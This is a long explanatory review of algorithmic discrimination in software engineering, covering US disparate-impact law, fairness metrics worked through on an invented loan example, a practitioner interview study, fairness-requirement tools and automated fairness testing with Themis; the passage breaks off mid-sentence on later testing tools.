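# Software engineering and algorithmic discrimination: what has been proposed, what is used and what works

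## How software comes to discriminate and where engineers can intervene

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software treats people worse because of race, sex, age or another legally protected attribute, or when its decisions disadvantage people who share such an attribute more than others without good reason. Banks use software to assess loan applications, employers to screen candidates, welfare offices to check claims, and online platforms to choose who sees an advertisement. People can lose a loan, job, benefit or home as a result, often without anyone intending the harm.

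In 2016, journalists reported that COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. That same year, the software Amazon used to decide which areas would get free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every neighbourhood around them had the service. After protests, the company reversed course within days. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) cited both episodes and argued that companies should test for discrimination before release, much as they test for other defects. This treats discrimination as a problem for software engineering, the discipline of specifying, building, testing and maintaining programs.

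### Four faults in one loan system

Suppose a bank commissions a program to decide who gets a loan. Applicants are either green or purple, a convention borrowed from Galhotra and colleagues, and colour stands for any protected attribute. In US credit law, these attributes include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. Under the specification, the program should approve people who are likely to repay. The team builds a model, a statistical rule that a computer derives from past applications. Each past application has a label, the recorded answer that the model has to predict.

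Software can discriminate because the protected attribute is itself an input. The application form has a field for colour, and nobody removes it. Colour helps predict the labels, so the model uses it, and two people with the same income and savings get different answers.

The team deletes the colour field, but the model still uses postcodes, and purple families mostly live in a few of them. Postcode is then a proxy, an input that is not a protected attribute but correlates with one. Postcodes are easy to drop, but savings are harder because they bear on repayment and also differ by colour. Galhotra and colleagues give the same example with age. If older people have more savings, a program that uses only income and savings will lend to a larger share of them, even without data on age.

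Labels can also introduce discrimination. The bank's archive records what its loan officers decided, not who would have repaid. If the officers turned away purple applicants whom they would have approved had they been green, a model that predicts those decisions well will reproduce their prejudice. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, since the team measures it against the same skewed labels. Using actual repayment as the label helps only partly, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

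The last fault appears after release. The bank starts with its existing customers, whose savings are similar across the green and purple groups. A year later it opens in a new town where purple residents have much less saved, and a gap in approvals appears even though the code hasn't changed. Galhotra and colleagues call discrimination measured on a particular population "apparent discrimination", and the makeup of that population can also hide a fault.

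### What the law distinguishes

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Using the colour field is a clear example, and deliberately picking a postcode to stand in for colour would be another. Most of the other cases concern disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever its author intended. A savings rule that shuts out the new town could be disparate impact, but the gap alone would not prove it, because the bank could answer that savings predict repayment.

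The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971 and in housing in 2015. It has never ruled on them in credit, where federal regulations had allowed them since the 1970s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), ended that because the Bureau concluded that the credit statute does not authorise such claims. Its main argument is that the employment and housing statutes contain language about the effects of a practice, while it finds none in the credit statute. The Bureau also worried that lenders who fear liability for gaps between groups will start to consider protected attributes to shrink them. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Many opponents cited the law's history, which includes a 1976 Senate report stating that courts were free to look at effects.

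The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. In October two civil-society groups sued to overturn it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the consumer law centre that helps represent them. States can set their own rules, and New Jersey has a disparate-impact rule that covers lenders. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the industry's challenge to it. If the invented bank were American, federal law would therefore clearly ban the colour field, but the law on everything else would be unsettled.

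### Four measures on twenty applicants

Lawyers can argue about justification case by case, but engineers need a criterion they can compute. The table shows twenty applicants from the bank's second year and two rules for deciding whom to approve. Rule A approves anyone with high savings. Rule B also approves purple applicants with middling savings.

| Colour | Savings | Applicants | Would repay | Approved by rule A | Approved by rule B |
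|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | High | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Green | Middle | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | Low | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Purple | High | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Purple | Middle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Purple | Low | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Group fairness is a family of criteria that compare statistics between groups. The simplest statistic is the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. Rule A approves 4 of 10 green applicants and 2 of 10 purple ones, so the rates are 40% and 20%, a difference of 20 percentage points.

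The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For the bank, this is 20% divided by 40%, or 0.5. The ratio and the difference can give different impressions of the same gap. If the bank had approved every green applicant and 80% of purple applicants, the difference would still be 20 points, but the ratio would be 0.8.

A comparison of error rates measures how often the rule is wrong about people in each group. Rule A refuses two of the six green applicants who would repay and one of the three purple applicants who would repay, so the rate of wrongful refusal is one third for both groups. Neither group has any wrongful approvals.

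Causal fairness, as Galhotra and colleagues define it, requires that changing only a person's protected attribute never changes the output. It does not use group statistics. Rule A passes because it does not use colour. Rule B fails because changing only an applicant's colour would reverse the answer for each of the six applicants with middling savings, who make up 30% of the table.

| Measure | Rule A | Rule B |
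|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 20 points | 0 |
| Impact ratio | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrongful refusals, green and purple | 33% and 33% | 33% and 0% |
| Wrongful approvals, green and purple | 0% and 0% | 0% and 14% |
| Decisions that flip with colour | 0% | 30% |

Each rule passes the test the other fails. Rule B is also roughly what the Bureau was worried about, a lender that closes a gap by using the protected attribute. That could count as disparate treatment in law.

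Both approaches miss some discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a program that lends to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and to a random 30% of purple applicants. The selection rates match, but the program treats the two groups differently. A causal fairness test detects this but misses discrimination through proxies. Rule A passes the causal test in the new town, as it did among the old customers, although purple applicants now get half as many loans as green ones.

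### The four-fifths rule

The usual threshold for an impact ratio comes from 1978 hiring guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency for workplace discrimination, still had in place in 2024. According to EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a gap large enough to call for scrutiny. The guidelines concern race, sex and ethnicity in employment, so they do not bind a lender, but the same calculation can be applied to loans. If green applicants are approved at a rate of 40%, purple applicants would need a rate of at least 32%, which means four approvals out of ten rather than three.

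A gap smaller than the threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. With only ten applicants of each colour, two more approvals would close rule A's gap. With a thousand of each colour and the same rates, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. An employer can defend a procedure that has adverse impact by validating it, that is, by producing evidence that it relates to performance in the job. Where two procedures serve about equally well, the guidelines call for the one with less adverse impact. They also start from the whole selection process and ordinarily leave its separate steps alone if the total shows no adverse impact, so a single step handled by software may not be assessed on its own.

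Federal support for disparate-impact rules is weakening. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards racial discrimination. In the department's view, a claimant must show that a specific practice caused a disparity and name an alternative that works equally well and produces a smaller one. The EEOC was already moving to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The statute itself still stands, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place.

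### Why no rule passes everything

One might hope that a cleverer rule C would satisfy all the group measures. On these applicants it cannot, and the obstacle is the base rate, the share of each group that would repay: 60% of green applicants and 30% of purple ones. Any group's selection rate breaks down as

selection rate = b × t + (1 − b) × f

where b is the base rate, t the share of repayers whom the rule approves, and f the share of non-repayers whom it approves. If t and f are the same for both colours, so that the error rates match, the gap in selection rates is the difference in base rates times (t − f). For rule A that is 0.3 × 2/3, which gives the 20 points above. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, and a rule with t equal to f approves repayers no more often than anyone else.

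Scores run into a related problem. Suppose the program reports a probability of repayment instead of a yes or no: 1 for high savings, 0.5 for middling and 0 for low. These scores are calibrated within each group, meaning that the fraction of people with a given score who repay equals that score. Repayers also average the same score in both groups, 0.83. But green non-repayers average 0.25 and purple ones 0.07, so the scores favour green applicants who don't repay over purple ones who don't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores can be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups, for both repayers and non-repayers, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

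Calibrated scores in a group must add up to the number of repayers in it. If repayers' scores average x and non-repayers' scores average y in both groups, then repayers × x + non-repayers × y = repayers, which rearranges to y / (1 − x) = repayers / non-repayers. The left side is the same for both colours, but the right side is 6/4 for green and 3/7 for purple, so all three conditions can hold here only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. A panel of human loan officers would face the same limit.

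The two sides of the COMPAS dispute had compatible findings. Critics showed that the errors fell unevenly on Black and white defendants, and defenders showed that the scores were calibrated for both groups.

Mathematics can't settle which measure to use, so somebody has to choose. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one. Wrongful refusals deny creditworthy people a loan, wrongful approvals cost the bank money and may leave a borrower in default, and selection rates matter most to someone who distrusts the labels or thinks that the base rates themselves reflect past injustice. The available data and access also limit the choice. Selection rates require only decisions and colours, and a causal test requires only the ability to run the program, but a full comparison of error rates needs the "would repay" column, which no real bank has for the people it refused. Choosing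 a measure is a design decision like any other trade-off in a specification, except that a team that waits until the results are in can pick whichever measure its system passes.

### Where engineers can intervene

A team has eight places to act, in roughly this order.

1. Requirements: the bank writes a fairness requirement, a checkable condition such as "the impact ratio stays at or above 0.8", before anyone builds the model.
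2. Data: engineers examine whom the past applications cover and what the labels really record, and they correct, reweight or replace what is skewed.
3. Training: engineers can change the learning process itself so that it gives up some accuracy for a smaller gap, one of several kinds of bias mitigation method.
4. Testing: testers run the program on chosen inputs and look for fairness bugs, mismatches between its behaviour and the requirement, using a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output is correct.
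5. Documentation: the team records where the data came from in a datasheet, and the model's intended use, limits and performance in a model card.
6. Release review: someone with the authority to say no reads the test results and decides whether the program goes live.
7. Monitoring: the bank recomputes its measures on real applicants after release.
8. Outside audit: a party with no stake in the product carries out a bias audit, a structured check for unequal outcomes.

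No single one of these would catch all four of the bank's faults. A test that changes an applicant's colour and compares the two outputs would reveal the use of the colour field. It needs no separate oracle, so tools such as Galhotra and colleagues' Themis can automate it, but it would miss a proxy. Any test that treats the labels as the truth can miss skew in them, so somebody has to ask at the data stage where the labels came from. The bank did not serve the new town before release, so only monitoring or a later audit would find the fault there.

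### Adoption, better numbers and less discrimination

Claims that such a measure "works" can rest on three different kinds of evidence. One is evidence of adoption, for example that the bank has published a model card or that its engineers run a fairness test before each release. This shows that the measure can be used in practice, but not whether it changes how purple applicants are treated.

Evidence on a metric shows that a number improved, typically on stored records. Replacing rule A with rule B lifts the impact ratio from 0.5 to 1.0. Refusing two of the four green applicants with high savings would do the same without giving a loan to any more purple applicants. The value of an improved metric depends on the choice of metric, and the records behind it may be skewed or out of date.

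Evidence that software reduces discrimination in use has to come from decisions about real people after release, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Kleinberg and colleagues note that risk scores usually feed into a larger process that ends with a person, such as a judge or a doctor. A loan officer who overrules the program mainly in favor of green applicants can undo whatever the engineers achieved. To show a reduction, the bank would have to compare branches with and without the new rule, ideally assigned at random, and count the loans that creditworthy purple applicants received.

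## Fairness as a written requirement: what 26 practitioners reported

Most requirements that teams write before they build a program concern functions, speed or security. In 2018, Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou, who had written *Fairness Testing* with Galhotra, proposed that requirements should also cover discrimination. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) quotes their line that "fairness needs to be a first-class entity in the software engineering process" and describes the lack of systematic design for fairness as the root cause of discrimination.

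For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build or manage AI systems. They recruited five through personal contacts and the rest through an open call on LinkedIn. About 102 people responded to the call, but roughly 40% later declined or stopped replying, and the researchers kept only those with practical experience. The invitations did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it.

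The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average and covered projects in 23 countries. Twenty of the 26 practitioners had five years' experience or less, and most worked in teams of four to twelve. Three listed finance or banking among their fields, five listed health care, and nobody listed hiring. Others worked on wireless communication, remote sensing or smart cities, where a protected attribute may never come up. One said that a model should predict traffic levels consistently across all road types, which is a sensible requirement but has little to do with discrimination.

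### What they meant by fairness, and when it came up

Twelve participants defined fairness in terms of data, which they said should be balanced, accurate and representative. Ten defined it in terms of the model's behaviour, saying, for example, that the model should not favour one gender. Four called it an ethical matter, and one of the four had no way to quantify it.

Some participants confused fairness with accuracy. One thought that a Covid-19 model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. A model can pass that threshold and still be wrong about most members of one group. For example, if a loan model judges 800 green applicants and 200 purple ones, and is right about 95% of the green applicants and 25% of the purple ones, its overall accuracy is 81%. When a participant did not know the concept of fairness, the interviewers explained it with an example, so some of the later answers partly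 reflect that explanation.

Participants usually became concerned about fairness when they looked at their data. Eight mentioned imbalanced or badly labelled data, and four mentioned groups with too many or too few records. An engineer in Ecuador trained a model on a dataset from the United States, and it kept making mistakes on Black people. Ten participants described finding a problem like this and then turning it into a requirement. Only three described writing measurable fairness goals into their development documents.

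This reverses the order Brun and Meliou had in mind. Starting from the data can also miss the loan officers' prejudice, which balanced and neatly labelled records can still reflect.

### Whether anyone wrote it down or checked it

Eleven participants kept fairness requirements on shared platforms such as Google Drive or the task tracker Jira. Ten had no official documentation, and one of them said everything went through internal meetings.

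At most three of the practitioners used explicit fairness metrics, according to both of the tallies that Boufaied and colleagues give, though the tallies disagree on the details. The others used ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, made informal checks or did nothing. In one rather good informal check, a chatbot developer sent the same query on behalf of Christians and Muslims and compared the answers, which is a manual version of the causal test. Later interviews on testing and toolkits cover such habits in more detail.

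Most participants put deadlines and performance ahead of fairness, which one participant called "a cherry on top of the cake". Sixteen left fairness out of decisions about performance, usability and delivery dates, six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value. Sixteen also put adding a missing feature ahead of fairness.

Their explanations give the best support in the interviews for making fairness a written requirement. A data science manager in North America said that teams would push fairness down the list unless somebody had explicitly framed it as a product requirement. A developer said that there had been no trade-off because there had been no fairness requirement. But the same manager described a dedicated fairness requirements document, model cards, several fairness metrics and entries in Jira, the fullest set of practices in the study, and Boufaied and colleagues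 still count this manager among the sixteen. A written requirement may get teams to discuss fairness without stopping them from setting it aside to meet a deadline.

### How much weight 26 interviews can bear

Boufaied and colleagues warn that volunteers may care more about fairness than their peers do, and that people may overstate their efforts because fairness is a socially desirable topic. Both effects would make practice look better than it is. The mix of fields has the opposite effect, since an engineer who ignores fairness in a wireless network may be doing nothing wrong.

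None of the participants agreed to further contact, so none of them checked the researchers' reading of the transcripts. The sample includes no large companies with dedicated responsible-AI teams. The researchers found no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region and take this as a sign that the problem is industry-wide. That seems too strong, because only six participants had more than five years' experience and a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. The interviews show that many kinds of team give fairness lower priority than other goals, but "16 of 26" is not an estimate for the industry, and the researchers do not present it as one.

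### Published advice has a similar gap

The same three researchers, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, also reviewed the grey literature available to practitioners (blog posts, reports and technical articles outside peer review) in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025). They kept 65 of 400 search results and extracted 686 passages, 202 of which concerned how to manage fairness during development.

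The largest group, 55 passages, covered model training and bias mitigation. Another 31 covered monitoring and evaluation, 30 covered data practices, and nine covered fairness testing. Only 14 covered requirements and policy principles, even though every search had included the word "requirement" or "specification". A reader of this literature would learn much more about repairing a model than about the requirements the repaired model has to meet.

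Interviewees reported doing less than even the popular advice recommends. Seven rebalanced or resampled their data, two used techniques on the model itself, and eleven had no technique. Monitoring is harder to compare because the interview guide had no question about it. Advice and practice do agree on the importance of data. Nguyen and colleagues classified 112 of the 231 passages on causes of unfairness as being about biased or unrepresentative data. Their counts measure how often a subject comes up but not the quality of the advice.

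### Rewriting "the system must not discriminate"

If the bank's first draft reads "the system must not discriminate", nobody could test it. A usable version needs at least six parts, and each involves a choice that an engineer has no special authority to make.

| Part | What the bank writes | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Green and purple applicants, also split by sex | Whose disadvantage counts |
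| Metric | Impact ratio | Whether access to loans matters more than equal error rates |
| Threshold | At least 0.8, with at least 500 decisions per group | How large a gap is tolerable |
| Population | Everyone who completes an application, counted separately in each town | Which people the bank answers for |
| Data source | Final decisions, including changes by loan officers; colour from a voluntary question hidden from the program | Whether to ask people their colour |
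| Person responsible | The head of lending, who must suspend the program after a failed quarter | Who has the power to accept delay and lost business |

Small changes to these entries can change whether a system passes. If the bank approves 40% of green applicants and 32% of purple ones, the impact ratio is exactly 0.8 and the system passes. But if purple applicants are half men and half women, the 32% could be an average of 44% for the men and 20% for the women. Purple men would then be the most selected group, and the ratio for purple women would be 20/44, or 0.45.

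The choice of metric matters just as much. Rule A from the twenty-applicant example has an impact ratio of 0.5, so it fails the bank's threshold of 0.8, but it would pass a requirement for equal rates of wrongful refusal. The threshold, which the bank borrowed from hiring, should apply only above a minimum number of decisions, because with ten purple applicants and a green approval rate of 40%, approving one more purple applicant raises the ratio by 0.25.

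The population being measured is easy to overlook. Suppose the old town has 1,000 applicants of each colour and 40% of each are approved, while the new town has 200 of each and 40% of green but only 20% of purple applicants are approved. Across both towns, 440 of 1,200 purple applicants are approved, or 37%. The ratio of the purple approval rate to the green one is then a comfortable 0.92, but in the new town alone it is 0.5.

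Nobody could calculate any of this if the bank deleted the colour field, which is the obvious remedy for its first fault. Making the question about colour voluntary solves part of the problem, although the people who skip it may differ from those who answer. The last row of the table is there because of what the interviewees reported about deadlines, since an analyst who can only write a memo is unlikely to stop a launch.

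This requirement is still incomplete, because rule B would meet the ratio by using colour directly. The bank could add causal fairness as a second condition. But if everyone with the same savings gets the same answer, the only rule that meets both conditions for the twenty applicants is to approve everybody. The bank would have to find better information about repayment, relax a condition or give up on automating the decision. An advantage of a precise requirement is that engineers can discover this conflict before anyone has written code, but they can't settle it for the bank.

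### Tools that help to write the requirement

Ferrara, Casillo and colleagues (2024), in *ReFAIR*, built a tool to automate part of this work. It reads user stories, which are short descriptions of a feature from a user's point of view. From these it classifies the machine learning task and the application domain, such as education or finance, then looks up which attributes are sensitive in that context. The lookup table covers 34 domains and draws on a catalogue of more than 250 datasets from fairness research. The tool's suggestions include caste and political affiliation, which a team in another country or field might not think of.

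ReFAIR achieved F1 scores of 97% for identifying domains and 90% for identifying tasks. F1 penalises both missed and false identifications. Ferrara and colleagues tested it on 12,401 user stories that they had generated with ChatGPT from the same list of domains and tasks, because they found no suitable real collection. Stories from a working team are likely to be messier. The tool also helps only with the first row of the bank's table. It can flag age as sensitive, but it does not set an acceptable gap between age groups.

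Values-based frameworks are meant to cover every step from a value such as fairness to a feature of the program. *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness* (Lazo, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, divides fairness into four dimensions: how a system distributes outcomes, what procedure it follows, what it explains and how it treats people. It breaks these dimensions down into more than thirty norms. The designer turns the relevant norms into requirements, looks for conflicts and then picks a design.

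Lazo used a loan system as an example. The norm that people should have some influence over the procedure became a requirement that applicants can explain their application, and then a text box on the form. The norm against bias was harder to turn into a requirement. Lazo followed a published decision guide and concluded that the labels were not trustworthy because the outcomes of refused applicants were missing. The guide then pointed to counterfactual fairness, which requires that an applicant would have received the same decision as a member of another group. When accuracy and bias suppression conflicted, Lazo gave accuracy a priority of 6 on a scale from 0 to 9. The number makes the trade-off explicit, but choosing it is still a value judgement.

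Twelve students, graduates and staff then tried a prototype in sessions of about an hour. They designed a loan system and afterwards audited a design someone else had completed. They each specified just under four requirements on average in roughly half an hour. Eleven of the twelve rated the tool useful overall, and ten said it helped them trace the design back to its value assumptions. It was weaker at helping them choose a design, and ratings fell as the tasks went on. Participants called the interface "intimidating" and "overwhelming".

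They also had to compare requirements in pairs to find conflicts. This quickly becomes unmanageable because n requirements make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nine need 36 comparisons and thirty need 435. The prototype test did not include resolving conflicts because that would have required real stakeholders.

In the audit, all twelve participants saw the same design, but only seven said they would consider its decision fair if it went against them. Two objected that a design document does not guarantee how the finished program will behave. Lazo had no comparison group and called the evidence inconclusive on whether the framework leads to fairer designs.

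In a second Delft thesis, *Multi-Level Fairness Framework*, Sethia (2021) applied the idea at the Dutch bank ING, interviewing nine people about three models. The interviews suggested that staff needed help with thinking of fairness in the first place, specifying it, and discussing it across roles that use different vocabularies. Sethia built a digital workflow for this and evaluated it in four further interviews. This brings the idea closer to practice, but the evaluation covered only whether staff found the workflow helpful and included no data on loans or customers.

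### Would better requirements prevent discrimination?

Lazo attributed biased behaviour largely to the absence of fairness requirements, and Ramadan and colleagues reason similarly. The claim holds only if teams write suitable requirements and stick to them under pressure, the finished program meets them, and people then receive fairer decisions than they otherwise would have.

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026), 27 pairs of students reviewed a list of proposed features for a loan system. Eight of the features risked unfairness, such as extra scrutiny for applicants from low-income neighbourhoods, a clear use of a proxy. On average, the pairs rejected a little under five of these. Another eight features would have promoted fairness, but the pairs gave top priority to only about two of them. This suggests that discussing requirements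 as they are written can stop some unfair features before anyone builds them, but not all. The instructions told students to lower the priority of anything they found discriminatory, and a working team may get no such prompt.

The study's title makes a stronger claim. Pairs with at least one LGBTQIA+ student rejected an average of 5.2 risky features, compared with 4.3 for the other pairs, but the other pairs gave top priority to more of the helpful features. Magalhães and colleagues sorted the pairs into these groups only after the task and ran no inferential tests, so the difference could be due to chance.

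The interview study is the main evidence on whether teams stick to the requirements they write, and its best-documented case is discouraging. None of these studies followed a requirement into a finished program or measured what happened to the people it was meant to protect. A fair test would give many teams the same brief, have a random half of them write measurable requirements, and run all the finished programs on the same applicants. That test would only show whether the requirements improved a metric, so a field trial would have to follow. Amsterdam specified fairness in advance for a welfare-fraud model, which is closer to practice but is a single case.

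## Themis and the automatic generation of fairness tests

Suppose the bank adds causal fairness to its written requirements, so that changing only an applicant's colour must never change the answer. To check that the program complies, a tester could try some pairs of applicants by hand, as the chatbot developer compared answers for Christians and Muslims. But the program accepts millions of different applications, so the tester would learn little from a few pairs. Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, which generates the applicants, runs the program on them and measures how often it discriminates.

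### Two scores from a list of fields

Themis needs the program, an acceptable margin of error, a confidence level and an input schema. The schema lists every field on the application form with the values it can take. The bank's schema might have two colours, three levels of savings, five income bands and forty postcodes, which makes 1,200 possible applicants. Themis works with categories, so somebody first has to divide quantities such as income into bands. It does not need the source code, the training data or any customer records.

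The group discrimination score is the largest difference in selection rates between groups, computed over all possible applicants instead of real ones. When there are several protected attributes, each group is defined by a combination of them, such as purple women over 40.

The causal discrimination score is the share of possible applicants for whom changing only the fields under test can change the program's answer. The tester chooses those fields. A high causal score for savings would be no cause for concern in a loan program, because its decisions ought to depend on savings.

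The group and causal scores can differ sharply. Suppose a program approves all green applicants and no purple ones in half of the postcodes, and does the reverse in the other half. It approves 50% of each colour, so its group score is zero. But changing only an applicant's colour would always reverse the decision, so its causal score is 100%.

Using pairs also lets Themis test a program without an oracle, which is a source of correct answers. Tests normally need one, but nobody knows whether an invented person would repay a loan. Themis only compares the program's outputs for the two people in a pair. If the outputs differ, the program has failed, whichever one was correct. Testers of language models use the same comparison on prompts. When the output is a number, such as an interest rate, the tester has to specify how large a difference counts as a failure.

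### How many invented applicants are enough

The bank could run all 1,200 applicants, but most schemas are far too large for that. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, mention a dataset with 19 fields and about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs. Themis therefore draws applicants at random, with every combination of values equally likely, and keeps track of p, the share of applicants so far whose answer flipped. After r applicants, the margin of error is

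error = z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

where z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Themis keeps drawing until the error falls below the margin that the tester chose.

Suppose the true causal score is 13% and the bank wants to estimate it to within 2 points at 95% confidence. Solving for r gives 1.96² × 0.13 × 0.87 / 0.02², or about 1,090 applicants. Each one needs two runs, one per colour, so the test takes about 2,200 runs. A margin of 1 point would need four times as many. The number of possible applicants does not appear in the formula, which is why sampling works even for enormous schemas. Because p is unknown at the start, Themis samples adaptively, recomputing the error as it goes.

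The formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If no answer has flipped, p and the computed margin of error are both zero. To guard against this, Themis draws a minimum number of applicants before it checks the margin. But if that minimum were 100, a program that discriminates against one applicant in a thousand would have about a 90% chance of showing no failures and passing.

Two further optimisations save runs. Themis caches every result, so it can reuse a run from a colour test when it tests age. It also prunes the search, which matters when the tester doesn't know which attributes to suspect and asks for every set of fields whose score exceeds some threshold. A form with 13 fields has 8,191 possible sets, and one with 20 fields has more than a million.

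Pruning relies on monotonicity, which means that adding a field to a set never lowers either score. If changing only an applicant's colour flips the decision, that change is still allowed when both colour and age may vary, so the applicant still counts towards the causal score. For the group score, suppose Themis splits purple applicants into older and younger groups. The approval rate for all purple applicants is an average of the two groups' rates, so one group's rate must be at least as high and the other's at least as low, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates cannot shrink. Once the score for colour alone exceeds the threshold, Themis can skip every larger set that contains colour.

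In a search for sets with a score of at least 75%, pruning cut the number of tests by an average factor of 2,849 for the group score and 148 for the causal score. A few extreme cases dominate those averages. In one, the number fell from 7,033,150 to 672, while in some other cases pruning saved less than a fifth of the tests. The geometric means, which extremes affect less, are 151 and 26. Pruning helps most with programs that discriminate heavily, because Themis can skip few sets when a program is nearly fair.

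### What Themis found in 20 models

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 instances of eight decision systems, where an instance is one system with a particular dataset and configuration. Twelve instances came from four systems that researchers had designed to avoid discrimination, and the other eight used standard learning methods with no fairness design. Some models predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and others whether people in a German dataset were good credit risks. These were research models built on public data, so the results concern methods that a bank might adopt, not actual bank decisions.

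Several of the models designed to be fair still discriminated. One decision tree, modified to avoid sex discrimination, had a group score of only 0.5 points for sex, but changing sex flipped the answer for 11% of the invented people. Its causal score for race was 38%. A different method, configured to avoid race discrimination, scored 0.08% on race and 34.5% on sex. An engineer who checks only the protected attribute would miss discrimination on the other one. Galhotra and colleagues found no clear evidence that the fairness-aware methods did better than the standard ones. The standard methods typically discriminated less, except for logistic regression.

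The highest score was 98.1%, for country and race together. In the detailed results, this score comes from a standard model with no fairness design, although the abstract presents it as a failure of techniques for removing discrimination. The highest score for a model from the fairness research was 77.2%, for the same decision tree when sex, marital status and race could all change.

In scores for combinations like these, a person counts if any one twin gets a different answer. The census data list dozens of countries, so each person has well over a hundred twins who differ in country, race or both. The model that scored 98.1% had a causal score of 0.05% for race alone. It was extremely sensitive to some combination of the two fields, which is a defect, but the 98.1% score does not mean that 98% of people would be treated worse because of their race.

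### Real applicants bring the proxies back

More seriously, drawing every combination with equal probability removes any connection between colour and savings or postcode, so neither can act as a proxy for colour. Galhotra and colleagues prove that, over all possible inputs, the group score can never exceed the causal score. A program that ignores colour has a causal score of zero, so its group score is also zero, however much it harms purple applicants in practice.

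The two rules from the twenty-applicant example show how misleading this can be. With two colours and three levels of savings, the schema allows six kinds of applicant. Rule A approves anyone with high savings, and rule B also approves purple applicants with middling savings.

| Score | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Group score, all possible applicants | 0 | 33 points |
| Causal score, all possible applicants | 0% | 33% |
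| Group score, the twenty real applicants | 20 points | 0 |
| Causal score, the twenty real applicants | 0% | 30% |

On invented applicants, rule A looks perfect and rule B looks bad on both the causal and group scores. On the bank's real applicants, the causal scores hardly change, but the group scores reverse, so rule B looks better than rule A on that measure.

Galhotra and colleagues address this by computing apparent discrimination scores. Instead of using the uniform draw, the tester gives Themis a set of real applications or a description of how often each kind of applicant appears. An apparent group score could have revealed the racial pattern in Amazon's same-day delivery areas before release, even though the software did not explicitly consider race.

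This answer is right in principle, but they did not test it experimentally. Themis also gives no confidence level for an apparent score, because the score's accuracy depends on how closely the test population matches the people who will apply. Once the bank has real applications that record applicants' colours, the apparent group score is the difference in selection rates, which an analyst could compute without Themis.

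Another way to catch proxies is to change more than the protected attribute. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) test a small hiring program that looks only at an applicant's college rank and years of experience, so changing ethnicity alone would flip no decisions. But in the simulated population, ethnicity affects which college people attend. When the tests adjusted college rank along with ethnicity, 2,250 of 30,000 decisions flipped.

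That worked because the simulation specified exactly how ethnicity affects college rank. A real bank would need its own model of how colour affects savings, and people could reasonably dispute both the model and whether savings should be adjusted at all. Holding savings fixed treats the difference in savings as a legitimate reason for different decisions, while adjusting them treats it as part of the disadvantage. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) describes this as a tension between changing one attribute with all else equal and also changing everything that depends on it. In a test for unduly favourable treatment, on data with a known bias, an all-else-equal method found cases, while the methods that made the adjustment found none.

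### Searching for failures instead of estimating a rate

Random sampling works well for estimating a rate but is inefficient for finding failures. If the causal score is 0.1%, a tester has to generate about a thousand applicants to find one failing case. Most later tools search for failures instead of sampling at random.

Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, describe how these tools usually work. A tool starts from seeds, typically records from the dataset, and searches widely until it finds some failing applicants, then looks for more near each one. Aequitas, an early successor to Themis, picks its seeds at random and makes small random changes to the fields of failing applicants, assuming that failures lie close together. If a purple applicant with an income of 30,000 fails, one with 31,000 may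 fail too.

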